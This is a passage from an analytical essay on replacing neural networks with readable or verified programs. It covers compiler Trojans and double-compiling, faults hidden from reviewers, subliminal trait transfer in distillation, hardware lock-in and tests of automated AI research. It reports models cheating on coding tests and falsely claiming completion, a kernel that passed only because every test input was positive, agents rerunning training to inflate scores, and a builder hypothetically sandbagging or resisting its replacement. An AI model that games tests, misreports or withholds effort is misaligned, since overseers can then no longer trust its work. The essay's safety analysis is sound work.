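If A matches its source, then A and B are two translations of the same source. They should produce the same output from the same input, so C should be identical to A. If A contains a Trojan horse that isn't in its source, B and C won't have it, so C will differ from A.

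Wheeler proved in his 2009 dissertation that the method works under stated assumptions, and tested it on four compilers, including the widely used GCC and a small compiler with a deliberate Trojan horse. The method requires that T can compile A's source and that A always produces the same output from the same source and settings. T may be slow or malicious, as long as nothing in it interferes with this particular test.

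An attacker therefore has to corrupt both compilers, and the defender can choose T after the attack. If the suspected attacker is an AI builder, an obvious choice for T is an old copy of a compiler that people wrote before such builders existed. Two compilers written by the same AI would provide a poor check, since both might contain the same trap.

A match shows only that the executable corresponds to its source, so somebody still has to review the source. The method also can't show that the builder itself is trustworthy, because the closest thing a neural network has to source code is its training program and data, and nobody can read those and work out what the trained network will do. Double-compiling can make the tools around the builder trustworthy, but it can't show whether the code the builder writes is safe to use.

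### Can reviewers find a fault that someone has hidden?

One worry about readable code is that there may be too much of it for people to read. *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (Lermen, 2026) estimates that 10,000 AI agents would write about a trillion tokens a day. A thousand people reading full-time would read roughly 100 million words a day, about one ten-thousandth as much.

But most of those tokens would be reasoning and discarded drafts, which nobody has to read to judge the finished program. At ten seconds a line, the same thousand people could read the 100 million lines in the constructability plan in about seven weeks. Ten seconds may be enough to follow an ordinary line, but not to rule out a deliberately hidden fault. Lermen adds that people tend to stop double-checking an automated process once its first few results are right.

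The Underhanded C Contest shows how well a programmer can hide a fault. Entrants write a C program that does a simple job and looks harmless but secretly does something malicious. In 2015 the job was to help inspectors verify nuclear disarmament by detecting fissile material. The winner, Linus Åkesson, wrote short, readable code that could make a fake warhead pass as a real one, according to *“Underhanded C” Contest Highlights Challenges For Nuclear Arms Control Verification Technologies*, an announcement by NTI, the non-profit that sponsored the round.

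The contest's scoring suggests that clear code is not enough to justify trust. Shorter and more readable programs earn more points, because hiding a bug in them is more impressive. Programs also earn more points if the bug could pass for an innocent mistake. Reviewers who found such a bug in an AI's code would not know whether the AI had sabotaged the program or made an error.

In another round, the program was supposed to black out part of a picture. The contest's organiser describes an entry that hid its fault in the code for reporting errors. The program set aside 32 bytes for an error message but wrote a longer one. The end of the message overwrote the number that controlled the blacking out, so a faint trace of the picture survived. A reviewer would be more likely to study the code that handles the picture than the code that reports errors.

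Wheeler notes in *Initial Analysis of Underhanded Source Code* that in 2003 a real attacker tried to subvert the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system.

The contest doesn't measure how often reviewers miss hidden faults, because it publicises the cleverest entries. Many of the tricks also depend on C, which lets a program write past the end of the memory it has set aside. Other languages prevent this, and Claude's proofs about 123 libraries rule out these memory errors. Developers can also ban code that is hard to review. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, for example, requires nearly every loop to have a limit that a tool can check. But no language prevents a medical program from using the wrong dose for one rare combination of drugs. Catching that error requires a reviewer who knows the right dose or a specification that includes it.

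Training can make hidden faults more likely even if the builder has no bad intentions. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that when developers train an AI on human approval, its remaining mistakes will tend to be the ones people can't see. Suppose a builder makes 100 mistakes in a program and reviewers find 90. Further training might teach the builder to avoid only those 90, so the next review would find no mistakes even though the program still had ten.

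Adding AI reviewers helps only if they make different mistakes. If three reviewers each miss one fault in ten, and their misses are independent, all three will miss only one in 1,000. If they are copies of the same model, they may all miss the same one in ten.

### What a proof leaves to the builder

With verified code, people have to trust the specification and the proof checker but not the builder. Specifications vary a lot in how much freedom they leave the builder.

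The builder matters less when the specification settles more of the program's behaviour. A specification for sorting numbers allows only one correct output for each list, so even a hostile builder can't influence the answer. But if a delivery planner's specification requires only a legal route that reaches every customer on time, thousands of routes may qualify. A builder could write a planner that always favours one fuel company's stations, and the proof that it meets the specification would still be valid. People could add a rule against this, but only if they thought of it.

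The checker needs protection too, and people can use double-compiling to test the compiler that produced it.

### Hidden traits in distilled models

In distillation, the builder's outputs become the replacement's training data. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can pick up a trait from data that seem unrelated to the trait. They called this subliminal learning.

In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment. They told a teacher model to love cats and asked it to continue short lists of numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything except numbers in the right format. Then they trained a student, which started as a copy of the same base model, on about 25,800 of the remaining examples. The student never saw the instruction about cats. They then asked the student in many different ways to name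 its favourite animal.

The result depended heavily on the training method. The student chose cats 3 percent of the time when Feng and colleagues adjusted all its weights, but 87 percent of the time when they allowed only a very simple adjustment to each block of weights. This is surprising because developers often restrict training in this way to keep a model from changing too much. Using more examples also strengthened the effect.

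Cloud and colleagues attributed the effect to the teacher and student starting with the same weights. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the teacher comes to love cats when one of its weights rises by 1 and another by 2, and that the model's answers about numbers depend on the sum of the two. The teacher's sum is now 3 higher than the student's. Training the student to match it raises both of the student's weights equally, by 1.5 each. If the second weight also controls how much the model likes cats, the student has acquired three quarters of the teacher's preference without seeing any text about cats. In a student with a different base model, those two weights would probably do something else.

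Later experiments mostly support this explanation, but a shared base model isn't strictly necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) used small Pythia models, some of which differed only in their random starting weights or training data order. They compared each student's probability of naming the teacher's favourite animal with that of control students, whose teachers had no such preference.

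| What teacher and student have in common | Runs in which the student beat every control | Median increase in those runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| They are the same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights, but not the order of the data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Order of the data, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

The effect is usually small without a shared model, but the largest increase in the last row was 61 points. Between larger models from different families, the effect can disappear. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that an OLMo student's rate of naming cats went from 1.5 percent to 1.7 percent after it learned from a Qwen teacher with a preference for cats.

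Researchers also disagree about how general the effect is. Tang and colleagues found it even when they trained all of a small model's weights, so *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) now looks wrong to attribute it to LoRA, a restricted kind of training. In related experiments, preferences have also passed through filtered ordinary text.

These experiments show that developers can't rule out hidden traits in a distilled network by inspecting its training data. A concealed plan is much more complex than a fondness for cats, though, and the experiments don't show that one could spread in the same way. Starting from an unrelated base model should reduce the risk considerably. A short rule list is safer still, because it shares no weights with the teacher and people can read it, although it will copy any bias in the teacher's answers.

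### When the work itself is hard to judge

People also have to decide whether the research behind a replacement is any good. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks the same question about AI safety research. He says people can examine the output, or they can examine the process that produced it, for example by studying how the AI behaves on tasks where they can check its answers. The harder the output is to judge, the more they have to rely on the process.

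Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it:

- In "number-go-up" work, they check whether a score improved. Program search belongs here.
- In normal science, they use experiments, predictions and mathematics. Decompilation is a good example, because researchers can remove part of a network and see whether the extracted program predicted the result.
- In conceptual research, they can only think and argue about it. Deciding what a general assistant's specification should say is largely work of this kind.

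Carlsmith is optimistic about the first two because people have a good record of judging such work. He is much less optimistic about conceptual research, where experts often disagree for centuries. AI can help people evaluate it by breaking a problem into smaller ones or by debating the answer, but he doubts that a crowd of ordinary online workers could judge new work in string theory that way. He proposes automating the experimental research first and using it to find better ways of checking the rest. Overall, he thinks there is "a real shot" at success.

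Bowkis and colleagues, most of whom work at the UK's AI Security Institute, are more worried. They argue that even an AI with no hidden aims could produce a convincing but badly wrong safety assessment. Someone has to judge a system's safety from hundreds of experiments, and if those experiments share a mistaken assumption, together they may be worth little more than one result. In most sciences, later failures expose such mistakes, but here the failure that exposes the mistake might be a catastrophe.

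People can check a replacement for a network more easily than alignment research as a whole, because the replacement is a program they can run, read and sometimes prove things about. Carlsmith's optimism seems justified for narrow jobs, but the warning from Bowkis and colleagues applies almost unchanged to a general system, because the claim that the new system is safe would rest on the kind of judgement they warn about.

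### Would the builder obstruct its own replacement?

A misaligned builder, meaning one with goals its developers didn't intend, might have a reason to interfere if the replacement won't pursue those goals. Lermen argues that a strongly superhuman misaligned system could resist correction and prevent people from replacing it. This is an argument about future systems, not an experimental result, and it assumes that the system is already powerful enough to stop them.

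Carlsmith gives reasons to think earlier AI builders would be less likely to scheme. To scheme, an AI needs long-term goals, an understanding of its own situation and the ability to plan. Writing one function or testing one circuit doesn't obviously require long-term goals, even if the whole project has a long-term goal. In 2025 he thought the models of the time were quite unlikely to be scheming, and he found it plausible that the first models able to do top-level alignment research wouldn't scheme either. He also takes seriously the opposite view, that any AI able to do science at that level would scheme by default.

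Models do cheat. In developers' tests of two older models, cited by Bowkis and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45 percent of impossible coding tasks, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing such a task 29 percent of the time. This behaviour is a good reason not to rely on a builder's own report of its results, but it looks more like an attempt to pass the test than to avoid replacement.

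The most worrying kind of obstruction would be sandbagging, Carlsmith's term for deliberately doing worse work than one is capable of. A good check might catch a fault that a builder put in the replacement. But a builder that secretly withheld a readable program would leave people with the same evidence as one that honestly couldn't write it, and they might conclude that the task was impossible. They could compare builders from different companies, or set problems to which they already had good solutions, but neither test would be conclusive if all the builders held back on the hardest tasks.

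People can therefore accept a verified program from a builder they distrust, if the specification leaves the builder little freedom and they control the checker and the compiler. They can also accept a readable program if it is short enough to examine thoroughly for sabotage. A distilled network, or a readable program with millions of unverified lines, still requires a trustworthy builder, because the available checks could miss too much. Even a perfect check can only reject bad work, so people need some other way to get a reluctant builder to do its best.

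## Do chips and software tie AI to neural networks?

Even a trustworthy replacement would have to compete with neural networks, and engineers have spent years designing chips and software that make neural networks fast. This holds back some alternatives much more than others. A new kind of network may run badly on today's chips, but a readable program can run well on the processor in any laptop. AI is making software much cheaper to write and convert, though it has lowered the cost of factories and data centres far less.

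### Why today's chips suit neural networks

Most of the computation in a neural network is matrix multiplication. The weights of a layer form a matrix, a table with one row for each unit. Each unit's weighted sum doesn't depend on the others in the same layer, so a chip can compute thousands of them at once.

A CPU, the main processor in an ordinary computer, is good at following long, varied lists of instructions. A GPU, or graphics chip, has many simpler parts that do the same operation on different numbers at once. Engineers developed GPUs for video games and animation, and in the 2000s researchers began using them for neural networks. *The Hardware Lottery* (Sara Hooker, 2020) gives an example of how much this helped. In 2012, Google researchers used 16,000 CPU cores for a network that recognised cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs.

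Hooker says an idea wins the hardware lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Neural networks lost this lottery for a long time because the tools of the time favoured readable programs. Researchers had most of the necessary methods by the end of the 1980s, but CPUs were too slow at matrix multiplication to train networks with many layers. LISP and Prolog, the main programming languages of AI research, were well suited to explicit rules but awkward for neural networks.

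Since then, the advantage of neural networks has reinforced itself, much like Arthur's increasing returns. GPUs made methods based on matrix multiplication look better, so more people used those methods, and chipmakers designed the next chips around them. Google's tensor processing unit (TPU), for example, was built specifically for such methods. Companies design for methods that already have customers because developing a new chip is risky. Hooker reports that a chip typically costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two or three years to develop, and that it makes economic sense only if people will use it for more than three years.

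*Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that hardware could again favor one approach over others, this time among neural networks. Chips designed for transformers may hold back text diffusion, which refines a whole passage in several steps instead of writing one token at a time. But researchers can also influence chipmakers. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends writing algorithms for new hardware before it is widely available, to help create a market for that hardware.

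### How a more efficient method can lose

A chip's peak speed is the number of operations it could do each second if all its parts were always busy. In practice they spend much of their time waiting for data. The time a job takes is therefore:

time = operations ÷ (peak speed × share of peak reached)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a chip has a peak speed of 1,000 trillion operations a second. A transformer needs 4,000 trillion operations for a job and runs at 40 percent of peak speed. A new method needs a tenth as many operations, but it runs at 2 percent of peak speed because the chip suits it badly.

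| Method | Trillions of operations | Share of peak reached | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transformer | 4,000 | 40% | 10 seconds |
| New method | 400 | 2% | 20 seconds |
| New method with better code | 400 | 10% | 4 seconds |

The new method needs a tenth as much computation as the transformer but still takes twice as long, so a researcher who timed both would probably give up on it. But it would match the transformer's speed if it ran at 4 percent of the chip's peak speed, and at 10 percent it would be two and a half times as fast. The result depends on how much effort has gone into the code.

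### Capsule networks

Paul Barham and Michael Isard encountered this problem while working on capsule networks. Researchers had designed these to better handle rotated objects and the way parts fit together into a whole, both of which ordinary image networks handle badly. According to Hooker, capsule networks run reasonably well on CPUs, but their performance "falls off a cliff" on GPUs and TPUs.

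Barham and Isard (2019), in *Machine Learning Systems are Stuck in a Rut*, blame software as well as chips. A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation on a chip. Engineers tune a few common kernels, so a method that needs a different operation has no tuned kernel to use. Tools available in 2019 could generate new kernels, but these were often slow. In one of their experiments, the generated kernel for a standard image operation was still eight times too slow after an hour of searching. The fastest way to run capsule networks was to assemble them from existing kernels, even though this meant copying and rearranging about 100 times as much data as necessary.

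Their other example is code readability. Programmers usually refer to the dimensions of a table by number, so a reader has to remember that dimension 2, say, is the height of an image. Names would be clearer, but they are difficult to add because kernels require the data in a fixed order. Nobody has much reason to write more flexible kernels while programming languages don't use names.

Hardware may not be the main reason capsule networks failed, though. *Capsule Network is Not More Robust than Convolutional Network* (Gu, Tresp and Hu, 2021) found that they lacked one of their supposed advantages over ordinary image networks, greater robustness. As with QWERTY, it isn't clear that the losing technology was better. Capsule networks are also neural networks. Their history is good evidence that chips and kernels can slow research on new kinds of network, but much weaker evidence about programs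 that don't need a GPU.

### What the industry has committed

Besides chips, the industry has invested in software, data centres and staff. Nvidia released CUDA, its software for programming GPUs, in 2007, and has since added libraries of carefully tuned kernels. Most researchers use these kernels through a framework such as PyTorch, which calls the right ones. Companies have also built data centres with enough power and cooling for these chips, and hired people who know how to train neural networks on them.

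Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended in October 2026, about twice as much as a year earlier, and $107.6 billion of it came from data centres. Its commitments to suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Nvidia has also agreed to buy Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

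Anthropic has committed to $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, mostly for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). About half of this falls before the end of 2030. Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026) puts the company's third-quarter revenue at $17.0 billion. At that rate, the commitments equal about 13 years of revenue.

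Some of this money could still go elsewhere. Of the $895.4 billion then committed, $213.8 billion (24 percent) was conditional or came with a right to terminate, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026). But Anthropic may have to pay for some of the capacity even if it doesn't use it, according to EconoTimes.

Such contracts charge for unused capacity, which makes a replacement less attractive, just as owning chips does. Suppose a chip costs $30,000 to buy and $10,000 to run over its lifetime, and a replacement could do the same work for $20,000. Before buying the chip, a company would save $20,000 by choosing the replacement. Once it owns the chip, using it costs only another $10,000, so the replacement is twice as expensive.

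The effect fades as chips wear out and contracts end. It also matters less for a readable program that costs almost nothing to run, because running it can be cheaper than running a neural network, even on chips the company has already paid for.

A company can stop using Nvidia's chips and still depend on neural networks. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes how Anthropic divides its work among chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD. The software that does this took years of investment. All these chips are good at matrix multiplication, which neural networks rely on, so competition among chipmakers may make neural networks cheaper and harder to replace.

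### Can AI write the missing kernels?

If a new method is slow because nobody has written good kernels for it, AI could write them. Language models already produce kernels that work, but their speed is harder to measure. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 247 problems. Kernels from the best model, GPT-5.5, ran on average 1.43 times as fast as PyTorch under the usual rules, but only 0.88 times as fast under stricter ones.

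Most of the difference came from turning on a standard PyTorch setting that speeds up matrix multiplication, which the usual test leaves off. The rest came from cheating. One problem was to write a kernel that replaces negative numbers with zero. All the test inputs were positive, so GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that returned them unchanged, which appeared to be 374 times as fast as PyTorch. However, the models in this study were at a serious disadvantage because they couldn't run their kernels and improve them.

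Coding agents can write correct kernels for several kinds of chip, but some of those kernels are slow. In *KernelGenBench*, Zang, Tao and colleagues (2026) had agents write kernels for 110 standard PyTorch operations on six kinds of chip, including Nvidia's and several from Chinese companies. Claude Code, using Claude Opus 4.6, wrote correct kernels for 83 to 96 percent of the operations, depending on the chip. Its correct kernels ran at 86 percent of the speed of existing ones on Nvidia's chip, but at 18 percent on a chip from an unnamed maker.

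A more specialised agent called AKO4all, using the same model, did better. Its correct kernels were as fast as the existing ones on Nvidia's chip and 7 to 12 percent faster on four of the other five. But an agent that does well on one chip may not do well on another. The agent AutoKernel, using the Chinese model GLM-5.0, got 87 percent of the operations right on Nvidia's chip and only 25 percent on one from Iluvatar CoreX. Some of the failures on the Iluvatar chip came from its compiler, which sometimes crashed.

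Porting the kernels cost very little compared with developing a chip. Claude Code needed 84 million tokens and nine hours of machine time on Nvidia's chip. The most expensive port, to the unnamed chip, took 173 million tokens and 18 hours, and it also produced the slowest kernels. Current models are well ahead of Opus 4.6, so they would probably get better results.

Newer models are good at writing correct kernels. *D2K-Bench* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses 26 demanding tasks from software that experts had already optimised. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 wrote correct kernels for all of them. When the researchers then gave the models the ideas behind the experts' kernels, without the code, the new kernels were about 47 percent faster on average. For example, one task updates a large matrix five times. The experts' idea is to combine the updates on a smaller matrix first,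 so that the large one needs only two.

The models had therefore missed some useful ideas, and a genuinely new method may have no expert to supply them. Less familiar operations are also harder to get right. On Nvidia's chip, Claude Code succeeded on 92 percent of the standard operations, but only 68 percent of the specialised ones that Zang and colleagues took from vLLM, a program for running language models.

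Still, most of these tests compare AI with code that experts have optimized for years. A new method has no such code, so AI only has to improve on a poor first version. In the invented example, the new method would overtake the transformer if better kernels raised its share of the peak from 2 percent to 5 percent. AI seems quite likely to make gains that large, which would remove much of the software disadvantage that Barham and Isard described.

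### Converting old code and writing new tools

Existing software is another reason to stay with a technology, because a company that switches may have to rewrite everything it has written for the old one. AI has made this rewriting cheaper too. De Moura reports that Amazon's cloud business, AWS, used AI to modernise 40 million lines of COBOL code for Toyota.

A new chip or programming language also needs a compiler. Claude agents wrote a 100,000-line C compiler in two weeks for less than $20,000. It can compile Linux and several widely used databases. At the same price per line, the 100 million lines in the constructability plan would cost about $20 million, or roughly 0.002% of Anthropic's commitments.

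That estimate is probably too low. C has a published standard and many existing compilers to learn from, whereas nobody has written a plainly coded general AI. De Moura also points out that nobody has verified the new compiler, and that its code contains fixed values only to pass the tests. *The New Compiler Stack* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 159 studies of language models in compilers and named correctness and scale as the critical hurdles. Proofs should help with correctness. De Moura expects that if AI wrote kernels and proved them correct, companies could cut months of testing to hours.

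### Factories are harder to change than software

AI can also help design chips. Hooker mentioned early experiments in 2020 that used reinforcement learning to decide where to place the parts of a chip, and thought they might reduce the cost. De Moura suggests that AI could deliver a provably correct hardware design in weeks instead of a year. But somebody would still have to manufacture the chip. Hooker cites an estimate that a factory cost about $7 billion in 2017. Hardware made from new materials can also take 10 to 20 years to develop.

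Reconfigurable chips avoid some of this expense because engineers can change their circuits after manufacture. But Hooker describes them as less efficient and painful to program, even for simple algorithms. AI could make the programming considerably easier, since it is a matter of writing code.

Typewriter makers could adapt their machines to the typists, but in AI the machines are now the expensive part. Language models can rewrite a kernel overnight, but they can't build a factory that quickly or release a company from a 20-year contract.

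### Which replacements need new hardware?

Most of the replacements that researchers have proposed would run on hardware that people already own.

| Replacement | Hardware it could use | Would new chips help? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A readable program for a narrow task | CPUs | Hardly |
| Verified software | CPUs | Hardly |
| Readable code with a small network, like Stockfish | CPUs | A little |
| A small distilled network | CPUs or GPUs | A little |
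| A sparse transformer | GPUs, inefficiently | Probably a lot |
| A network for brain-like or optical chips | Experimental chips | It couldn't run properly without them |

A readable program usually makes one decision after another, and each may depend on the last, so it leaves most of a GPU idle but runs well on a CPU. It may also need far less computation than a network, as the *AutoHarness* game programs did.

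Neural networks got the hardware they needed because gamers had already paid for the development of GPUs. Readable programs are in a similar position because they can run on the CPUs already in phones, laptops and servers, so they don't need a chipmaker to take a risk on new hardware.

Sparse transformers are less suited to today's chips. When only one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, a processor could in principle skip 99.9 percent of the multiplications, but a chip designed for full matrices may still multiply by every zero. Hooker wrote in 2020 that hardware couldn't yet exploit zeros scattered irregularly through a network, and expected the next few generations of chips or kernels to correct this. Better support might save some of the extra computation that Gao and colleagues' readable models need. If so, this is the clearest case in which today's hardware makes a more transparent kind of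 AI look worse than it is.

Nobody knows what hardware a readable program with the abilities of a large language model would need. It might have to search through so many possibilities that CPUs would be too slow, and then it would face the same problem as capsule networks.

For narrow tasks, though, chips are no obstacle to switching away from neural networks, and the existing chips would still be useful afterward. A company could replace a thousand small networks with readable programs and still buy more GPUs than before to run the language models that write and repair those programs.

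## Will automated AI research find alternatives or only improve neural networks?

A company can run a readable program on chips it already owns, but nobody has invented a readable design for a general AI system. AI now does a growing share of the research at the leading laboratories, so it might invent one, or it might work only on improving neural networks.

The outcome depends on two abilities: improving a known method against a clear measure, and inventing a new approach and developing it while it still scores worse than the old one. AI systems are already very good at improving known methods. They have mostly failed tests of invention, although some of this year's results in mathematics suggest that they can be original when a computer can check the answer exactly.

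### Why a good new idea can score badly

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a laboratory's best neural network scores 80 on a test. One AI agent adjusts the training procedure and reaches 81. Another writes the first version of a readable system, which scores 30 but could reach 95 after two years of work. A laboratory that keeps whatever scores highest will keep the adjustment and drop the readable system. Program search has a similar weakness because it builds mainly on high-scoring programs. Neural networks did badly in such comparisons for decades, while computers were too slow to train large ones.

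An AI that does research may be especially likely to improve neural networks rather than look for alternatives. It learns what research looks like from published work, and most recent AI papers are about neural networks. Developers then improve it with reinforcement learning, which works best when a computer can score the result. Choosing a new research direction is harder to score because success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The usual benchmarks also don't reward a system for being readable.

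On the other hand, the published work includes decades of papers on approaches that people abandoned, and an AI can read them all. Its labour is also cheap. A person who spends five years on an unfashionable idea may damage a career, but an agent has no career to lose. Suppose a serious attempt at a neglected idea costs $3,000 and has a 1 percent chance of success. A hundred independent attempts would cost $300,000, and the chance that at least one succeeds would be:

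1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63 percent

This is a strong argument for cheap research labour, but it holds only if the attempts fail for different reasons and someone can recognise the one that succeeds.

### Can a model reinvent a training method?

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a training method as good as SDPO, a recent human-made method that neither had seen. In SDPO, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Each AI had 3,000 hours of GPU time, a strong existing method to beat, and no internet access.

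Sol's method achieved 35 percent of SDPO's improvement but made training much slower. When Epoch compared the methods after similar training times and counted only the legitimate part of Sol's work, the figure fell to 15 percent. Even that gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models also exaggerated their results. They repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a better score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing.

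SDPO was probably in the newer models' training data, but they still didn't match it. GPT-6 Astra came closest by partly reconstructing SDPO. Fable 5.1 tried to implement it but gave up after several experiments went badly. A model that abandons a method that works after a bad start seems unlikely to persist with an unproven one.

Epoch has tested only one invention so far, SDPO, and Owen and Bye say recent models score far better than models from a year ago would have. But SDPO is a way to train neural networks, so even a perfect score would not have shown that AI can find an alternative to them.

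### Agents that gave up too early

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, ran a more open-ended test. They gave AI agents the main research questions from two unpublished papers and had the papers' authors grade the results. One question was about the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when the tables of data a model receives no longer resemble its training data. The agents used Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for running the model, and separate funds for GPUs.

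The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments. But the authors rejected both papers, giving the one on personas 2 out of 6 and the one on data 1 out of 6.

The agents' first ideas were reasonable, and the authors recognised some of their own early approaches among them. But the agents tested them on small sets of artificial or hand-picked data and dropped them too quickly. The personas agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours, with about 110 hours left, and then wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. AI reviewers kept criticising the drafts, but the agents added caveats instead of starting again. Both left more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

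Kirgis and colleagues repeated the data question with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw many of the same failures. Some of them attribute the failures to a lack of creativity or judgement, and others to "epistemic lock-in". Either way, the failures weaken the argument based on a hundred cheap attempts, because a hundred copies of one agent might all drop the ambitious ideas for the same reason.

The study has clear limits. It covers only two papers, the graders knew that an AI had written the submissions, and the instructions required a paper, which may have encouraged the agents to write up failures. The core team is also known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. Kirgis and colleagues could not test Anthropic's strongest model because Anthropic had restricted Fable 5's ability to do advanced AI research. That restriction may also help explain Fable 5's poor result in Epoch's test.

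Newer models may be better at learning from failure. Kirgis and colleagues cite an experiment in which leading models did not improve at a complex board game after 30 attempts. Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 have since improved substantially over ten games.

Models' judgement still seems to lag behind, though. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, asked models to design new evaluations for its researchers as part of the tests in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. This roughly matches the expectations of AI researchers interviewed for *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024), who thought engineering would be easier to automate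 than coming up with ideas.

### Faster progress on neural networks

AI doesn't need much originality to speed up research on neural networks. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, which makes Claude, examining how much AI was helping the company. They interviewed about 15 employees, studied internal data and concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

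That estimate is quite uncertain. Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's capabilities index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). The figure drops to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI assistance and is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain it (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). METR observed no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding (Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026).

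OpenAI's networks also seem to be improving faster. The company published measurements of how well 13 of its models predict unseen code after basic training. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the models' error has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. AI may not be the main reason. gw (2026) suggests in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI fixed problems that had held back its training, then applied two years of accumulated human research and a lot of spare computing power at once.

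Whatever the cause, all of this is progress within the present paradigm. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, writes in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that today's methods mostly use the intelligence of a trained predictor instead of designing something from scratch. He describes training the predictor as a simpler but "less interpretable" process.

Faster research could help an alternative catch up or leave it further behind. Suppose that neural networks lead by 60 points on some measure and gain 10 points a year, while the alternative gains 25. The time it needs to catch up is:

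years = lead ÷ (alternative's yearly gain − neural networks' yearly gain)

| What AI doubles | Neural networks' yearly gain | Alternative's yearly gain | Years to catch up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 10 | 25 | 4 |
| Progress on neural networks only | 20 | 25 | 12 |
| Progress on both | 20 | 50 | 2 |

If AI tripled progress on neural networks alone, the alternative would never catch up. METR measured only how fast neural networks are improving, so its finding fits either of the last two rows.

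### What automated searches have found

Researchers have long used computers to search for better AI designs. Neural architecture search, which became popular in the late 2010s, tries different arrangements of a neural network's layers and connections, so it can produce only neural networks.

AutoML-Zero, which Google researchers published in 2020, was much less constrained. It started with empty programs and randomly added basic mathematical operations, such as multiplying two tables of numbers. Each program had three parts, which set up its memory, made predictions and learned from examples. The search repeatedly selected the programs that classified small images most accurately and modified them. It reinvented simple neural networks, including the standard way of training them, then found a somewhat different model that multiplies pairs of inputs together. The search began with almost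 no assumptions and still ended up close to the present paradigm, which is some evidence that neural networks are a natural solution and not just an accident of history. However, the choice of operations and image tasks also favoured them.

Recent searches start from language models and usually have less room to move away from neural networks. Prime Intellect had agents speed up the training of a small language model with 124 million parameters. The agents started with a procedure that took 3,290 steps to reach a fixed level of accuracy. They knew that a better one existed, and the claimed record at the time was 2,600 steps. The changes that worked best were to the optimiser, the rule that sets how far each weight moves. Autoresearch, a 2026 project by Andrej Karpathy, runs a similar search on the training code of a small transformer.

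The Darwin Gödel Machine is a coding agent that rewrites its own code. It keeps a branching archive of earlier versions, so the search can return to an older design instead of always building on the latest one. This could keep an idea from being dropped because its early results were poor. But the agent rewrites only the ordinary code around a language model, and it still relies on that model for its reasoning.

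Even an AI that generates its own research ideas may keep working on neural networks rather than look for alternatives. The AI Scientist, an automated research system described in *Nature*, wrote a paper reporting that a technique failed to improve how neural networks learn, according to The Point's *AI scientists are changing research institutions* (2026).

| System | What the search can change | How it scores a change | Does the result leave the neural paradigm? |
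| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neural architecture search | The layout of a network | Usually accuracy | No |
| AutoML-Zero | A whole learning algorithm | Accuracy on small images | Slightly |
| Prime Intellect's agents | How a small language model trains | Steps to a fixed accuracy | No |
| Autoresearch | Training code for a small transformer | Training error or efficiency | No |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Code around a language model | Coding tests | No |
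| AlphaEvolve | Any program with an evaluator | An automatic score | Sometimes, for narrow jobs |

AlphaEvolve goes furthest towards alternatives to neural networks because its user can ask for an ordinary program, as Google did for its data centres. But none of the systems in the table has produced a general alternative.

### What the mathematical results show

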